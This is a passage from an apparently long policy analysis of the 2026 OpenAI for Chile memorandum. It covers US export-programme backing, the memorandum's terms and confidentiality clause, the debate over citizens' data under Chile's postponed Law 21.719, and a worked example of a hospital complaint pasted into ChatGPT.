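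After a referral, the lending agency still has to decide whether the project is sound and the buyer can repay. If a Chilean ministry wanted a $20 million system from one of the consortia, for example, the department could refer the project to a federal lender, which might lend Chile part of the price or guarantee a bank's loan. Chile could then spread the cost over several years, but it would owe the money and could spend the loan only on the American system.

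### What American support means without a purchase

Most of these benefits are of no use to OpenAI for Chile at present. Export reviews matter mainly when a company ships advanced chips, and the memorandum includes no data centre to put them in. A federal lender has nothing to finance because Chile has not bought anything.

The American government was more involved in the Qatari deal, announced a week after the Chilean one. The Department of Commerce, which did not sign the Chilean memorandum, made the Qatari agreement itself and promised to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI and the rest are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. In return, Qatar accepted security requirements for physical and network access to the chips, and the department will check that it follows them.

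That leaves diplomatic help. At the launch, the department planned to set up a website connecting American companies with "trusted foreign buyers" and to use its commercial officers around the world, along with American ambassadors and other diplomats, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. "Supported by" could mean that an official introduced the two sides, that the embassy in Santiago encouraged the agreement, or only that the department agreed to have its name on it.

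The programme's support could become more important if Chile decides to buy. The programme was due to open a second phase on 30 November 2026, letting companies apply for help with a single deal without offering the whole stack. That would suit a ministry that wanted ChatGPT or Codex but not chips.

The US Department of Commerce already lobbies for American companies on a large scale. In October it said that its Advocacy Center had helped win more than $383 billion in deals since January 2025, over five times the figure for the same period under President Joe Biden (*Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals*, 2026). The total presumably includes deals that the companies would have won without help, so it is a poor measure of the lobbying's effect. It does show that American officials see helping companies win foreign contracts as a normal part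 of their job.

This could make a tender awkward for Chile, because the American embassy might support one of the bidders. However, several of OpenAI's strongest rivals are also American, and some may be in the same export programme. The US government might then prefer to back American suppliers in general, which would put pressure mainly on Chilean and Chinese suppliers.

### What OpenAI and Washington gain

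OpenAI presents its agreements as a public benefit. In the Maltese announcement it said it was "turning intelligence into a global utility" that people should be able to use like electricity. The agreements also have a commercial side. When the free year ends, Maltese users who rely on ChatGPT Plus will have to pay for it or give it up, unless the government extends the offer. At the Singapore launch, Denise Dresser, the company's chief revenue officer, spoke for OpenAI about the partnership.

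Chile is a much smaller market than the UK, but OpenAI gets access through the monthly meetings and an example to show other Latin American governments. Chile doesn't have to spend anything for OpenAI to get these benefits, so a free first stage is a sensible investment for the company.

The US government is open about its motives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a department press release, reproduced by TMTS, that exporting full packages would strengthen American economic and national security and deepen ties with allies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke of "cementing America's position as the indispensable engine" of secure AI. *Washington Working to Expand AI Globally* (Tews, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, describes the programme as a way to use economic and diplomatic strength to "shape the global AI marketplace before others do".

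Some critics share that aim but doubt that companies such as OpenAI need the programme. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, told the department that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others were already winning large deals abroad on their own. ITIF's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) warned against requiring every partnership to go through the programme. The department has since described its National SI Center as the "primary national gateway" for these exports. Companies can presumably still export without using the centre, but the description is close to what ITIF warned against.

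OpenAI's record supports ITIF's argument. The company signed with the UK two days before Trump's order, and with Malta and Singapore while the department was still collecting proposals. It would probably have agreed a memorandum with Chile without the programme. The American label may have helped Lincolao more than it helped OpenAI, because it let her present an agreement with a company as part of Chile's relations with the United States.

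The label is a disadvantage in countries that want good relations with both Washington and Beijing. In *America's AI Exports Program*, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, counts Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria among these "swing states" and warns that American officials and companies will have to be careful there. Chile is not one of its examples, but it sells more to China than to any other country, so it has its own reasons to be careful.

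*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) gives a more critical account from the UK, where technology has become part of a wider trade negotiation. The UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum between the two governments, covered AI research, common standards and exports of American models and data centres. Companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Kirkwood explains that talks later stalled over Britain's tax on digital services and its online safety rules. They restarted in February 2026, but both disputes remained unresolved, and the United States has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

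OpenAI for Chile is an agreement with a company and contains no trade terms, so the US government cannot use it in quite the same way. The US government also has less reason to try, since Lincolao already favoured the American approach to AI rules.

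## How the memorandum was negotiated and what it says, March to November 2026

Lincolao signed the memorandum about eight months after President Kast took office, following a series of official contacts with OpenAI. The public knows little about the negotiation but more about the three-page text, because El Mercurio obtained a copy. Some of the claims the minister made publicly in the first days go well beyond that text.

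### The contacts before the signing

On 19 November Lincolao called OpenAI for Chile a "diplomatic, scientific and technological agreement". She said the ministry was making similar agreements with other organisations to build a strategy for modernising "everything we have" (Puranoticia, *Ministra Lincolao defiende acuerdo con OpenAI*, 2026).

The earliest reported contact was in the spring. *OpenAI for Chile* (Schock, 2026) cites Chilean press reports from May that the government had talked to OpenAI and other technology companies on a trip to Silicon Valley. The business newspaper Diario Financiero found no firm commitments at that stage. Schock writes for a German smart-home site that produces its news with AI tools, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Cooperativa's *Los vínculos previos entre la ministra Lincolao y OpenAI* (2026), which describes the meeting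 with Altman as the end of a series of official steps begun in 2026.

A larger Chilean group met OpenAI in August. Chile Pacific Foundation's *AI Mission Chile-California 2026* (2026) describes a delegation of nearly 40 people from government, business, Congress, universities and civil society, who spent six days in San Francisco and Silicon Valley. The Chile California Council organised the trip, which also included meetings with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Stanford University's AI institute. It is unclear whether anyone from the science ministry went, so the trip may have been unrelated to the memorandum.

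The August meetings show that several of OpenAI's competitors were willing to talk to Chileans. The ministry does not seem to have said why it chose OpenAI, or whether it asked Google or Microsoft for a similar offer. It presumably had no duty to seek competing bids, because it wasn't buying anything.

The AI agreement that Lincolao had announced a few days before this one was with ElevenLabs, a company that makes artificial voices.

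#### Her career in the United States

Cooperativa's headline refers to "earlier links" between Lincolao and OpenAI, but the article makes a much weaker claim, that she had several contacts with the technology industry during her career in the United States. No evidence seems to have emerged that she worked for OpenAI or owned shares in it. Chilean ministers must publish a declaration of their interests and assets, so any shares she held should be on record.

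Her background may help explain how a minister from a country of about 20 million people got a signing with Altman himself and why she prefers American AI policy to European policy, though neither would be improper.

#### The foreign ministry's review

Lincolao has said that the foreign ministry reviewed and authorised the document. She is the only public source for this, and the review is not public.

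A foreign ministry would normally check whether the wording creates duties the state did not intend and whether the agreement suits the country's foreign policy. It would not normally judge whether ChatGPT is a good tool for Chilean officials or whether OpenAI offers good terms on data. So the review gives some reassurance about the memorandum's legal form, but very little about its content.

The word "diplomatic" could also mislead. A memorandum with a company is not a treaty, so it did not need approval from Chile's Congress, as a treaty would. Lincolao probably did not need the finance ministry's approval either, because her ministry promised no money. The finance ministry had objected to her draft AI law two weeks earlier.

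### The signing in San Francisco

El Mostrador reported that Lincolao travelled to the United States to sign. She met Altman on the sidelines of the Silicon Valley & The World conference, and Constantin notes that Altman also spoke there.

24 Horas puts the signing on Monday 16 November, while Schock puts it on Tuesday 17 November, the day of OpenAI's announcement. Monday must be right, because Cooperativa published the news at 10:33 on Tuesday morning in Santiago, when it was 5:33 in San Francisco.

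The news came at a bad time for the minister, during a conflict in her ministry. El Mercurio's first report was headlined *En medio de la crisis en Ciencia, Lincolao anuncia acuerdo con OpenAI* ("Amid the crisis in Science, Lincolao announces agreement with OpenAI"), and the newspaper syndicate GDA kept the headline when it republished the article (2026).

### The stated aims

The memorandum's general purpose is to help Chile "rethink the functioning of government and the delivery of services" through safe and responsible use of AI, according to the text that Grupo de Diarios América quotes. The aim to "explore mechanisms of support for the technological infrastructure" of the science ministry is the only one of the four specific aims that is hard to understand.

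The phrase could mean help with the ministry's software, free use of OpenAI's models up to some limit, or just advice on what to buy. It is not a promise of a data centre, because the parties state elsewhere that they make no commitment to infrastructure in Chile.

### The three lines of work

CNN Chile, which gives the fullest account of how the parties plan to pursue these aims, lists three lines of work. None is specifically about the ministry's infrastructure, which probably belongs with the ministry's administration.

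#### The ministry's administration

The parties will look into using AI in the science ministry's own administrative processes. The ministry may ask OpenAI to help it introduce new models and to advise and train its staff. El Español's *OpenAI y Chile firman un acuerdo* (2026) describes the same limits, and Constantin refers to "the science ministry's paperwork".

The planned work starts with one fairly small ministry, although the memorandum also mentions opportunities in health and other fields. Other reports make the plan sound much bigger. 24 Horas describes "the modernisation of the management of the State", with direct solutions in areas such as health. If officials at the ministry use AI to sort correspondence or draft routine letters, it will not noticeably affect patients waiting for hospital appointments.

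#### Civil servants' skills

The parties want practical training adapted to each person's work. It may cover how to use AI tools well, check their results, protect sensitive information and keep a human in charge.

Schock, summarising OpenAI's announcement, adds that the training could include "train the trainer" workshops, in which OpenAI would teach a small group of officials who would then teach their colleagues. This could reach many officials without OpenAI sending many staff to Chile, but most of those officials would learn from someone who had only recently learned the subject. The parties have not announced how many people they want to train, or when.

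#### Startups

The ministry and OpenAI intend to help Chilean entrepreneurs build AI into their products and apply it to the ministry's priorities. The help may include access to OpenAI's programmes and technology, technical guidance, mentoring and introductions to public institutions. Schock also mentions universities.

#### How firm the wording is

All three lines use weak verbs. The parties will "investigate", "seek" and "encourage", the ministry "may" ask for support, and the training "may" include certain topics. The parties can write a firmer work plan, but for now Chileans can learn more from these lines about what the parties discussed than about what will happen.

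### The products

The list of products goes further than the lines of work. ChatGPT Work, Codex and OpenAI's advanced models could all be useful in the ministry's administration. The other products are harder to place:

- **ChatGPT Edu** is for universities, but none of the three lines is about teaching or research. Universities appear only as organisations that startups might meet.
- **Health tools** would need a hospital or the health ministry, and neither has joined.
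- **Cybersecurity tools** could help almost any public office. However, Chile has had a national cybersecurity agency since 2025, and it is not a party to the memorandum.

Most likely, the list shows what OpenAI has to offer, and nobody has yet matched the products to Chilean needs. The parties agreed only to explore these products, so the list does no legal harm.

Starting from brand names is still odd. A public body that wants to keep its options open would normally choose a task first, such as summarising 300 grant applications, and then ask which products could do it. Starting with the products makes it more likely to look for tasks that suit them.

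### The joint committee

El Mercurio refers to monthly "working tables" and CNN Chile to a working committee, evidently the same thing. The committee is to choose the first public bodies and uses and, Constantin reports, set goals. Schock adds that its first work plan will have milestones. If the parties count the month from the signing, the first meeting is due by mid-December 2026.

According to 24 Horas, the committee will also assess progress. This is a weakness, because the people who plan the projects would also judge them. OpenAI wants a success it can show to other governments, and the ministry wants to justify an agreement that critics attacked within a day. None of the press accounts mentions an independent member. The memorandum doesn't seem to prevent a university or the state's auditors from doing the assessment instead.

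#### How other public bodies can join

Other public bodies can join only as far as their legal powers and budgets allow.

Chilean public bodies may do only what the law empowers them to do. A municipality could use AI to answer questions about its own building permits, for example, but could not use it to analyse people's tax returns, because that is the tax service's job.

The budget may be the harder condition, at least in 2027. Chile's government sends the next year's budget to Congress by the end of September, and Congress has 60 days to act on it. Lincolao and Altman signed the agreement in mid-November, when that process was almost over. Few public bodies can have budgeted for projects under the agreement, so those that want one next year will probably have to take the money from something else.

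### The confidentiality clause

The agreement includes a confidentiality clause, El Mostrador reported the day after the signing. Such clauses are common when a company starts talks with a possible customer. OpenAI might want to show the ministry an unreleased product or discuss a weakness in its security, and the ministry might want to describe unannounced plans.

A narrow clause would protect only information that one side had marked as secret, but a broad one could also cover the committee's minutes, its work plan and OpenAI's advice to the ministry. An outsider would need those documents to judge whether the agreement was working.

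Chilean law limits what the parties can keep secret. Under the constitution, the acts of state bodies and the documents those acts are based on are public unless a law passed by a special majority makes them secret. A minister and a company can't create a new exception by signing a memorandum. If a journalist asked for the work plan, the ministry would need a legal ground to refuse, and the clause alone should not be enough.

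Confidentiality could also cause trouble in a later tender. If OpenAI spent six months helping the ministry work out what it needs and the ministry then invited offers, fairness to Google or a Chilean firm would require the ministry to share what OpenAI had learned about the ministry's systems and needs. The ministry might not be free to share all of this if the clause covered OpenAI's advice. The simplest solution would be to exclude such information from the clause, or to have OpenAI agree in advance that the ministry may publish it.

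### What the parties do not promise

The memorandum commits neither side to investments, minimum purchases or infrastructure in Chile. OpenAI's announcement mentions only investment and purchases, but investment would include infrastructure.

Some of these exclusions favour Chile and others favour OpenAI. The lack of a minimum purchase protects Chile, because software suppliers often ask large customers to pay for a fixed number of users. If a ministry committed to 1,000 users at $20 each a month, for example, it would owe $240,000 a year even if only 200 officials ever logged in. Under the memorandum, a disappointed ministry can stop buying the software.

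The lack of investment mainly protects OpenAI, which does not have to open an office in Santiago, hire Chileans or put money into startups. In Singapore, by contrast, it announced both investment and jobs. Without infrastructure in Chile, OpenAI's models will presumably run on computers abroad, at least at first, which matters for the dispute over citizens' data.

The parties have declined to promise any of this, but they have not ruled it out. They could agree on an investment or a purchase next year without changing the memorandum.

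### What they left for later

Most of the practical questions are still open, and the parties plan to settle them in different documents.

| Question | Where the parties are to settle it |
|---|---|
| Which public bodies and uses come first | The joint committee's work plan |
| What activities take place, who gets access and what each side provides | Separate agreements |
| Which services a public body buys, and at what price | A contract for each purchase |
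| How the supplier handles data and keeps them secure | "Future contracts" |

The rules on data are to come with the contracts, but advice and training could start before anyone has signed one. If an official on a free course practised on real documents from the office, OpenAI's ordinary terms would apply unless the ministry had negotiated others for the course. The ministry could avoid this problem by using invented documents in the training.

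El Mercurio reports that the memorandum does not specify any use of state databases, while Cooperativa reports that it does not authorise OpenAI to access them. Both can be true, because leaving a use unspecified does not authorise it. Still, the omission was enough to start the argument.

### From a free first stage to paid projects

El Mostrador is the main source for the order of the two stages, the free one and the paid one. Combined with the other reports, its account suggests the following sequence:

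1. The committee chooses a public body and a task.
2. OpenAI gives advice or training without charge.
3. The public body decides whether it wants a project of its own.
4. If it does, it finds the money and buys the service under a separate agreement.
5. The contract sets the price, the security requirements and the rules on data.

The parties have not announced how long the free stage will last, or whether it includes accounts for ChatGPT and Codex. Advice and workshops alone would cost OpenAI little and leave the ministry with some knowledge it could use with any supplier. Free accounts for hundreds of officials would be more useful from the first day, but would also get them used to one company's product before the state had compared it with others.

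It is also unclear whether the word "free" is in the memorandum. El Mercurio reports that the text requires a separate agreement for any purchase, but does not mention a free stage. That stage may come from the ministry's explanation of how it expects the work to go. Because the memorandum is not binding, OpenAI could start charging for its help even if the word is there. The ministry could then refuse to pay and lose only the help.

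Even a free stage takes up officials' time. If 100 officials take a two-day course, the state gives up 200 working days, close to a full year of one person's work. That is probably worth it if the course is good, but it is a reason to record how much the officials use what they learned.

The boundary between the stages could also be difficult. For example, an OpenAI engineer might help the ministry build a trial version of a tool that checks whether grant applications are complete. If the trial works and the ministry wants to use the tool every day, it would have to pay for the model. A tender at that point would come late, because the tool would already contain OpenAI's model, and a rival would have to be much cheaper or much better to make the ministry start again. The ministry could prevent this by building the trial to work with more than one company's model, or by holding the tender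 before the trial starts.

Lincolao's statements about purchases have become stricter. On 19 November she said that the state hands over data only in "a purchase process or tender", which leaves room for a direct purchase. She later promised a tender for any commercial relationship, CNN Chile reported, which would rule out a direct purchase. That promise would bind a later minister only if it were made a written rule.

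### How the parties want to measure success

The measures are time saved, quality of service and user satisfaction. CNN Chile says people notice these "day to day". They may come from the ministry's statement rather than the memorandum, because El Mercurio's account of the text does not mention them.

These measures make sense for a service that deals with the public, such as a civil registry. They fit the planned work less well because the science ministry mostly serves researchers, universities and companies, and many of its internal processes have no outside users. It would be better to measure whether the training enables officials to spot a mistake in an AI system's answer, and whether the startups' products find customers.

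It is also somewhat unclear whose time counts. 24 Horas describes it as the time people save in their daily lives. An official who writes letters twice as fast saves the ministry time, but citizens gain only if the replies reach them sooner, so the ministry would have to measure both savings.

Patricio Cofré, who leads data and AI work at the consultancy EY, welcomed the agreement and its focus on training. He told El Mercurio that the challenge would be to carry it out with clear rules on data and measurable results, both of which the parties have so far postponed.

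### What Lincolao and OpenAI said about it

Public statements about the agreement were broader than the planned work on almost every subject.

| Subject | The memorandum, as the press reports it | What Lincolao or OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|
| Chilean party | The science ministry, with others able to join | OpenAI: a partnership with "the Government of Chile" |
| Public services | Work starts with the ministry's own administration | Lincolao: solving problems, "especially in health" |
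| Research | An opportunity, with no line of work | Lincolao: it will allow Chile to drive scientific discoveries |
| Jobs | Training for civil servants | Lincolao: training for technology jobs, many of them remote |
| Companies | Startups | Lincolao: small and medium-sized firms as well |
| Technology | OpenAI's products, with no commitment to infrastructure in Chile | Lincolao: Chileans are "creators of sovereign technology" |
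| Data | Terms left to future contracts | Lincolao: "there is no exchange of data" |

Some of the minister's claims are ordinary political enthusiasm, though a few could still come true. If the startups do well, for example, they may create remote jobs. But the parties have no plans to train people outside the civil service for such jobs, and they have set no target for making Chile the Latin American technology "hub" that Lincolao described to 24 Horas.

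Her claim about sovereign technology is the hardest to defend. She said after the signing, "We are not passengers", but OpenAI owns the models on the list, decides when to replace them and can change their price. A Chilean startup could build and own a product that uses them, but it would still depend on OpenAI for most of what the product does. Latam-GPT comes closer to what she described, even though it started from an American model.

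Lincolao also told El Mercurio that ten other countries had joined OpenAI for Countries, and the newspaper named South Korea, the UK, Italy, Ireland, Australia and Germany among them. The UAE, Malta and Singapore have also joined, which makes nine. Her figure is plausible if she left out most members of the separate education scheme, such as Greece, Jordan and Kazakhstan.

In *Acuerdo entre Gobierno y OpenAI enciende alarmas por entrega de datos personales* (Martínez, 2026), Lincolao names Germany, Australia, the UK and Estonia as models for Chile. Estonia's work with OpenAI, however, is mainly in education, which is not one of the Chilean memorandum's lines of work. The British memorandum has so far produced few results.

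President Kast publicly defended the agreement during a visit to China, and Lincolao said she felt "absolutely backed", as Martínez reported. She blamed the doubts on people not knowing how such international agreements work. She was right that a memorandum of understanding does not by itself hand over anyone's data. But most Chileans had to judge the agreement from newspaper reports and her statements, and those statements described a much larger project than the one she had signed.

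## The dispute over citizens' data

The morning after the signing, Carolina Gainza, undersecretary of science under Boric, said that with this agreement they "hand over the state's data", according to Cooperativa's *Exsubsecretaria de Ciencia cuestiona acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI* (2026). The press accounts of the memorandum contain nothing that supports her claim.

### The charge and the reply

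Gainza spoke a day before El Mercurio published its account of the text, so she may not have known what the text contained. Gael Yeomans, a deputy who leads the left-wing party Frente Amplio, phrased most of her criticism as questions. She wrote to Lincolao and Rossi asking for a complete copy of the memorandum and its annexes.

CNN Chile's *Diputada Yeomans (FA) oficia a ministra Lincolao tras acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026) reports that Yeomans asked whether OpenAI would get access to state databases, personal data or restricted information. She also asked where the company would store this information, whether it could train its models on it, and whether anyone had assessed the risks beforehand. Finally, she asked whether the agreement was connected to the 412 million pesos (about $400,000) that the draft 2027 budget sets aside for a new programme of access to AI computing.

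Lincolao answered that in a memorandum "one explores, one talks", and that the state hands over data in a purchase or a tender, Puranoticia reported. In her letter to El Mercurio, she called data protection a "guiding principle" of her strategy, according to CNN Chile. Eduardo Cretton, a deputy from the right-wing party UDI, congratulated her and said some of the critics seemed to want the state to remain a "pedal-powered tank", Grupo de Diarios América reported. His remark did not address where the data would go.

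The agreement gives OpenAI no access to state databases and leaves the rules on data to future contracts. This supports Lincolao on the main point, and Gainza's charge does not accurately describe what the minister signed.

Lincolao's more general claim that data move only in a purchase or tender is wrong, because officials can paste data into a free ChatGPT account, and some presumably already do. Her reply also covers only the memorandum, while Yeomans's questions about storage and training mostly concern what comes after it. The ministry does not seem to have answered those questions in public.

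*Ministra Lincolao, muéstrenos lo que firmó* (2026), a column in El Mostrador, correctly points out that personal data, unlike memoranda, have no exit clause. The ministry can abandon the memorandum at no cost, but a patient whose medical record has leaked cannot make it secret again. This is a good reason to settle the data terms before officials get their first accounts, but a weaker reason to refuse a memorandum that transfers no data.

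#### Claudia López's warning

The researcher Claudia López made a narrower criticism. The risk, she told Cooperativa, is that later contracts concentrate citizens' information in a single supplier.

Suppose a hospital, a municipality and a family welfare office each buy ChatGPT for their staff. Each contract may be legal, and none of the three gives OpenAI a database. But after two years, OpenAI's computers could hold one woman's complaint about her medical treatment, her application for a housing subsidy and her letters about a custody dispute. Even if OpenAI has promised to keep the three customers' files separate and not to read them, a single break-in or foreign court order could expose all of these records.

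López's warning is the best criticism about data because it is consistent with the text and does not assume bad faith. It also describes a problem officials could easily miss if they reviewed the contracts one at a time.

However, governments already keep much of their email and many of their documents with a few large cloud companies. If Chile spread the same information over ten suppliers, thieves would have ten targets, and some of those suppliers would probably have worse security than OpenAI.

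### Law 21.719

The constitutional lawyer Tomás Jordán said that Lincolao's decision to sign "va al descampado" (roughly, that she went into open country without shelter). In El Mostrador's *Jordán por acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026), he explains that Chile's new data rules are not in force and that the country has no AI law.

Chile has an older data law, Law 19.628 of 1999, and its constitution has protected personal data since 2018. In Cooperativa's *Expresidente del CPLT criticó eventual postergación de un año* (2026), Marcelo Drago, a former head of the Transparency Council, which oversees public access to state information, says the constitutional right protects people from control through their personal information. So existing law would apply if a ministry gave OpenAI its files tomorrow.

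But the 1999 law is weak. It did not create a data protection authority, its fines are small, and people usually have to go to court if an office misuses their data. Law 21.719, published in December 2024, rewrites most of the 1999 law to follow European models.

#### Duties of public bodies

Under the new law, a public body can use personal data without consent for the tasks the law gives it, and for little else. For example, a public hospital may read a patient's complaint to answer it, but may not use the letter to advertise a private clinic.

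The public body must collect no more than it needs, tell people what it does with their data, keep the data secure and report breaches that put people at risk. Citizens can ask to see, correct or delete the data the body holds about them, with some exceptions. Health data count as sensitive, so stricter rules apply.

A public body must carry out an impact assessment before it starts anything likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment is a written analysis of what could go wrong for the people whose data the body uses, and what it will do about it. Yeomans was in effect asking whether the ministry had done one. The ministry hardly needed one for a memorandum that involves no transfer of data, but a project using patients' letters would be different.

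The law also covers outside companies that handle data for a public body. The company and the public body need a written contract that states the purpose, the duration and the kinds of data. The company must follow the public body's instructions and delete or return the data at the end. If it uses the data for its own purposes, the law treats it as responsible for that use.

The head of a public body can lose between 20% and 50% of a month's salary for serious breaches. That is probably a better deterrent than fining the organisation, because taxpayers would pay that fine.

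#### The agency

The new Personal Data Protection Agency is to supervise companies and public bodies, issue rules, handle complaints and impose penalties. By law it should have been operating by 1 June 2026, but Marusic (2026) reported in August, in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, that it had missed this deadline. Associations of large companies used the delay to ask for a postponement, arguing that they had no legal certainty without an agency.

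The president appoints the members of the agency's council with the agreement of two thirds of the Senate. This should protect the agency's independence, since a government rarely controls that many seats. It also lets the opposition delay the appointments.

#### Transfers abroad

The rules on transfers abroad matter most for OpenAI, whose servers are mostly outside Chile. A public body may send personal data to a country with an adequate level of protection, or to another country if a contract or a certified compliance system provides enough safeguards. There are some exceptions, such as when the person has expressly agreed.

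The agency is supposed to decide which countries protect data adequately and to publish model clauses for transfer contracts. Until it exists, there can be no official decision on whether the United States qualifies, and a hospital would have to write its own clauses and hope that the agency later accepts them. The 1999 law has no comparable system for transfers.

### Did the law take effect on 1 December 2026?

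Very probably not, because Congress voted in November to postpone it to 15 October 2027.

The government sent the bill to the Senate at the start of September. It originally planned to delay the law by a year, to 1 December 2027 (Flisfisch and Vilches, *Novedades Nueva Ley Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026). In August, Drago had argued for a delay of six months at most, and only so that the government could set up the agency. The Senate's constitution committee unanimously approved the bill in principle on 20 October. The bill did not change the substantive duties, but it raised the number of councillors from three to five (Senado de Chile, *Protección de datos personales*, 2026). By the end of the month, the senators had brought the date forward to October 2027 (CNN Chile, *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027*, 2026).

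On 18 November, two days after Lincolao and Altman signed, 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reported that Congress had approved the postponement. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported that the bill also brings forward the naming of the councillors, and that the government expects the agency to set out how it will apply the law before October 2027.

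The postponement of Law 21.719 very probably took effect before 1 December, when the law was due to apply. A Chilean law takes effect only when the state gazette publishes it, and the government had less than two weeks to publish the postponement and strong reason to hurry. If it was late, Law 21.719 applied for at least a few days without an agency to enforce it.

Penalties may take effect even later. *Nueva Ley de Protección de Datos* (2026), by the law firm Guerrero, and *Gobierno ingresa proyecto de ley que posterga en un año* (2026), by the law firm Carey, describe changes to the penalties during the law's first year. Under the bill as the government introduced it, the agency could respond to a breach with a written warning during those twelve months. If Congress kept that provision, a public body could receive only a warning for a breach until October 2028.

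Yeomans argued that, given the delay, nobody should hand over any Chilean's personal data until the law is in force. Taken literally, this would stop ministries from using ordinary cloud services, which they could hardly do without. But it is a quite reasonable rule for OpenAI's first projects, because the ministry could start with the many useful tasks that need no personal data, such as summarising a regulation or fixing the code of a public website.

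Anyone can still prepare during the delay. *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), a column in El Mostrador, argues that the extra ten and a half months make sense if the government uses them to appoint the council, set up the agency and publish its guidance. According to the column's headline, the impact assessment "does not wait for the Agency". The science ministry could write an assessment for its first project with OpenAI and publish it next month.

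### A patient's complaint in ChatGPT

A woman writes to a public hospital in Chile to complain that she waited nine hours in the emergency department and that a nurse talked about her epilepsy in front of other patients. Her letter includes her name, identity number and telephone number. The official who handles complaints has 40 to answer by Friday, so he pastes hers into ChatGPT and asks for a polite reply.

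What happens to the letter depends mainly on which account he is using. In late 2025, OpenAI's published terms treated consumer accounts very differently from business ones:

| Question | The official's own account, free or Plus | An account under a business or government contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The hospital, and OpenAI for its own uses | The hospital, with OpenAI acting on its instructions |
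| Where does OpenAI store the letter? | In the United States and elsewhere, with no choice for the user | Abroad, but some customers can choose the region |
| How long does OpenAI keep it? | Until the user deletes it, then normally up to 30 days | On the larger plans, as long as the customer decides, then normally up to 30 days |
| May OpenAI train models on it? | Yes, unless the user has switched this off | No, unless the customer agrees |

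OpenAI revises its terms often, so the hospital would have to check the version in force when it opened its accounts. ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Edu, both listed in the memorandum, presumably come with business terms.

#### Who is responsible

The hospital is responsible in both cases, because it received the letter and decides what to do with it. A business contract at least sets out what OpenAI may do, but the hospital has no such agreement when the official uses his own account, because he accepted OpenAI's terms himself when he signed up.

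That is probably already illegal. The 1999 law requires a company that processes data on someone else's behalf to have a written mandate setting out how it may use the data, so the postponement of the new law does not excuse the hospital. The official could face disciplinary action. The patient's original complaint was about a breach of confidentiality, and this would be a second breach.

#### Where OpenAI stores the letter

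The official cannot choose where the letter goes if he uses his own account. In late 2025, some business customers could choose a region for their data, and the options included Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan but no country in Latin America. Unless OpenAI has since added one, the letter would leave Chile even if he used a business account.

The choice of region applies mainly to stored text. The computers that run the model may be somewhere else, so a hospital that wanted its text stored and processed in the same place would have to ask for both.

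#### How long OpenAI keeps it

ChatGPT saves conversations so users can return to them. If the official never deletes this one, it could stay in his account for years, including after he leaves the hospital. An organisation with one of the larger business plans can limit how long everyone's conversations are kept, for example to 30 days.

Deletion has exceptions for security and legal obligations. In 2025, for example, an American court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumer chats, including ones that users had deleted. The order lasted several months and did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. A future order might cover them, and a contract with a Chilean hospital could not override it.

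#### Whether OpenAI may train on it

If the official used a consumer account with the default settings, OpenAI could use the letter to train later models. He could turn this off, but the hospital cannot check that he did, or that several hundred colleagues did so on their own phones. Even with training off, if he rated an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI could use that conversation.

A future model is very unlikely to reproduce this woman's letter. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and OpenAI says it tries to reduce the personal information in that data. Still, she wrote the letter to a hospital and did not agree to its use in training a model. If she objected later, OpenAI could delete the letter, but it could not easily remove whatever the model had learned from it.

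#### What a business account does not solve

With a good contract, OpenAI would not train on the letter, and the hospital could decide when to delete it. But the hospital would still have to show that the official needed to send all of it. He didn't need to, because ChatGPT can write an apology for a nine-hour wait without knowing who had waited.

The easiest protection is to remove the name and numbers before pasting the text. This does not always make a letter anonymous, but it would greatly reduce the harm from a leak, and the hospital could teach it in ten minutes.

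### What a later contract would need

A contract that allowed this hospital to use ChatGPT for complaints should settle at least these points:

- **Use.** OpenAI uses the letters only to provide the service. It does not train on them, even if an official rates an answer.
- **Place.** The contract names the countries where OpenAI stores the letters and those where the model runs. It also contains the safeguards that Law 21.719 requires for transfers abroad, although the law is not yet in force.
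- **Deletion.** The hospital sets the time limit. When the contract ends, OpenAI returns or deletes everything, including backup copies, and confirms this in writing.
- **People.** OpenAI says which of its employees and subcontractors can read the letters, and for what reasons. It keeps a record each time one of them does.
- **Breaches.** OpenAI tells the hospital within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, so that the hospital can warn its patients.
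- **Court orders.** If a court or an agency demands the letters, OpenAI tells the hospital before it complies, unless the law forbids this.
- **Checks.** The hospital and the state's auditors can verify all this, or at least get an independent auditor's report.
- **Changes.** OpenAI cannot change the data terms during the contract by updating a page on its website.
- **Separation.** OpenAI keeps the hospital's data apart from those of other public bodies and does not combine them.

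The last point addresses part of López's warning. It would stop OpenAI from combining several offices' files into a profile of one citizen, but a single company would still hold all of those files.

A single hospital is unlikely to get all of this from a company of OpenAI's size. Chile would have a better chance if one ministry negotiated for the whole state. But a ready-made contract would encourage every public body to choose OpenAI, which is the concentration López worries about. The state could avoid this by writing the same data terms into every tender for AI services.

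It would also have to apply them to any free accounts that officials get in the first stage of OpenAI for Chile.

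## The dispute over depending on one foreign company

Many objections to OpenAI for Chile would apply even if citizens' data never left the country. Cooperativa's *Exministra Etcheverry cuestionó acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI* (2026) reported that Aisén Etcheverry, Boric's former science minister, was concerned about "the nature of the company" and the lack of a national technology strategy. She said a partnership between the state and a company did not trouble her in itself.

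### The objections

Etcheverry, now vice-rector for research at Alberto Hurtado University in Santiago, mentioned lawsuits against OpenAI in the United States over cybersecurity and the protection of minors. She told a radio station that OpenAI was "not just any company" and was involved in many "quite controversial" cases, according to CNN Chile's *Exministra Etcheverry cuestiona acuerdo de IA entre Lincolao y OpenAI* (2026).

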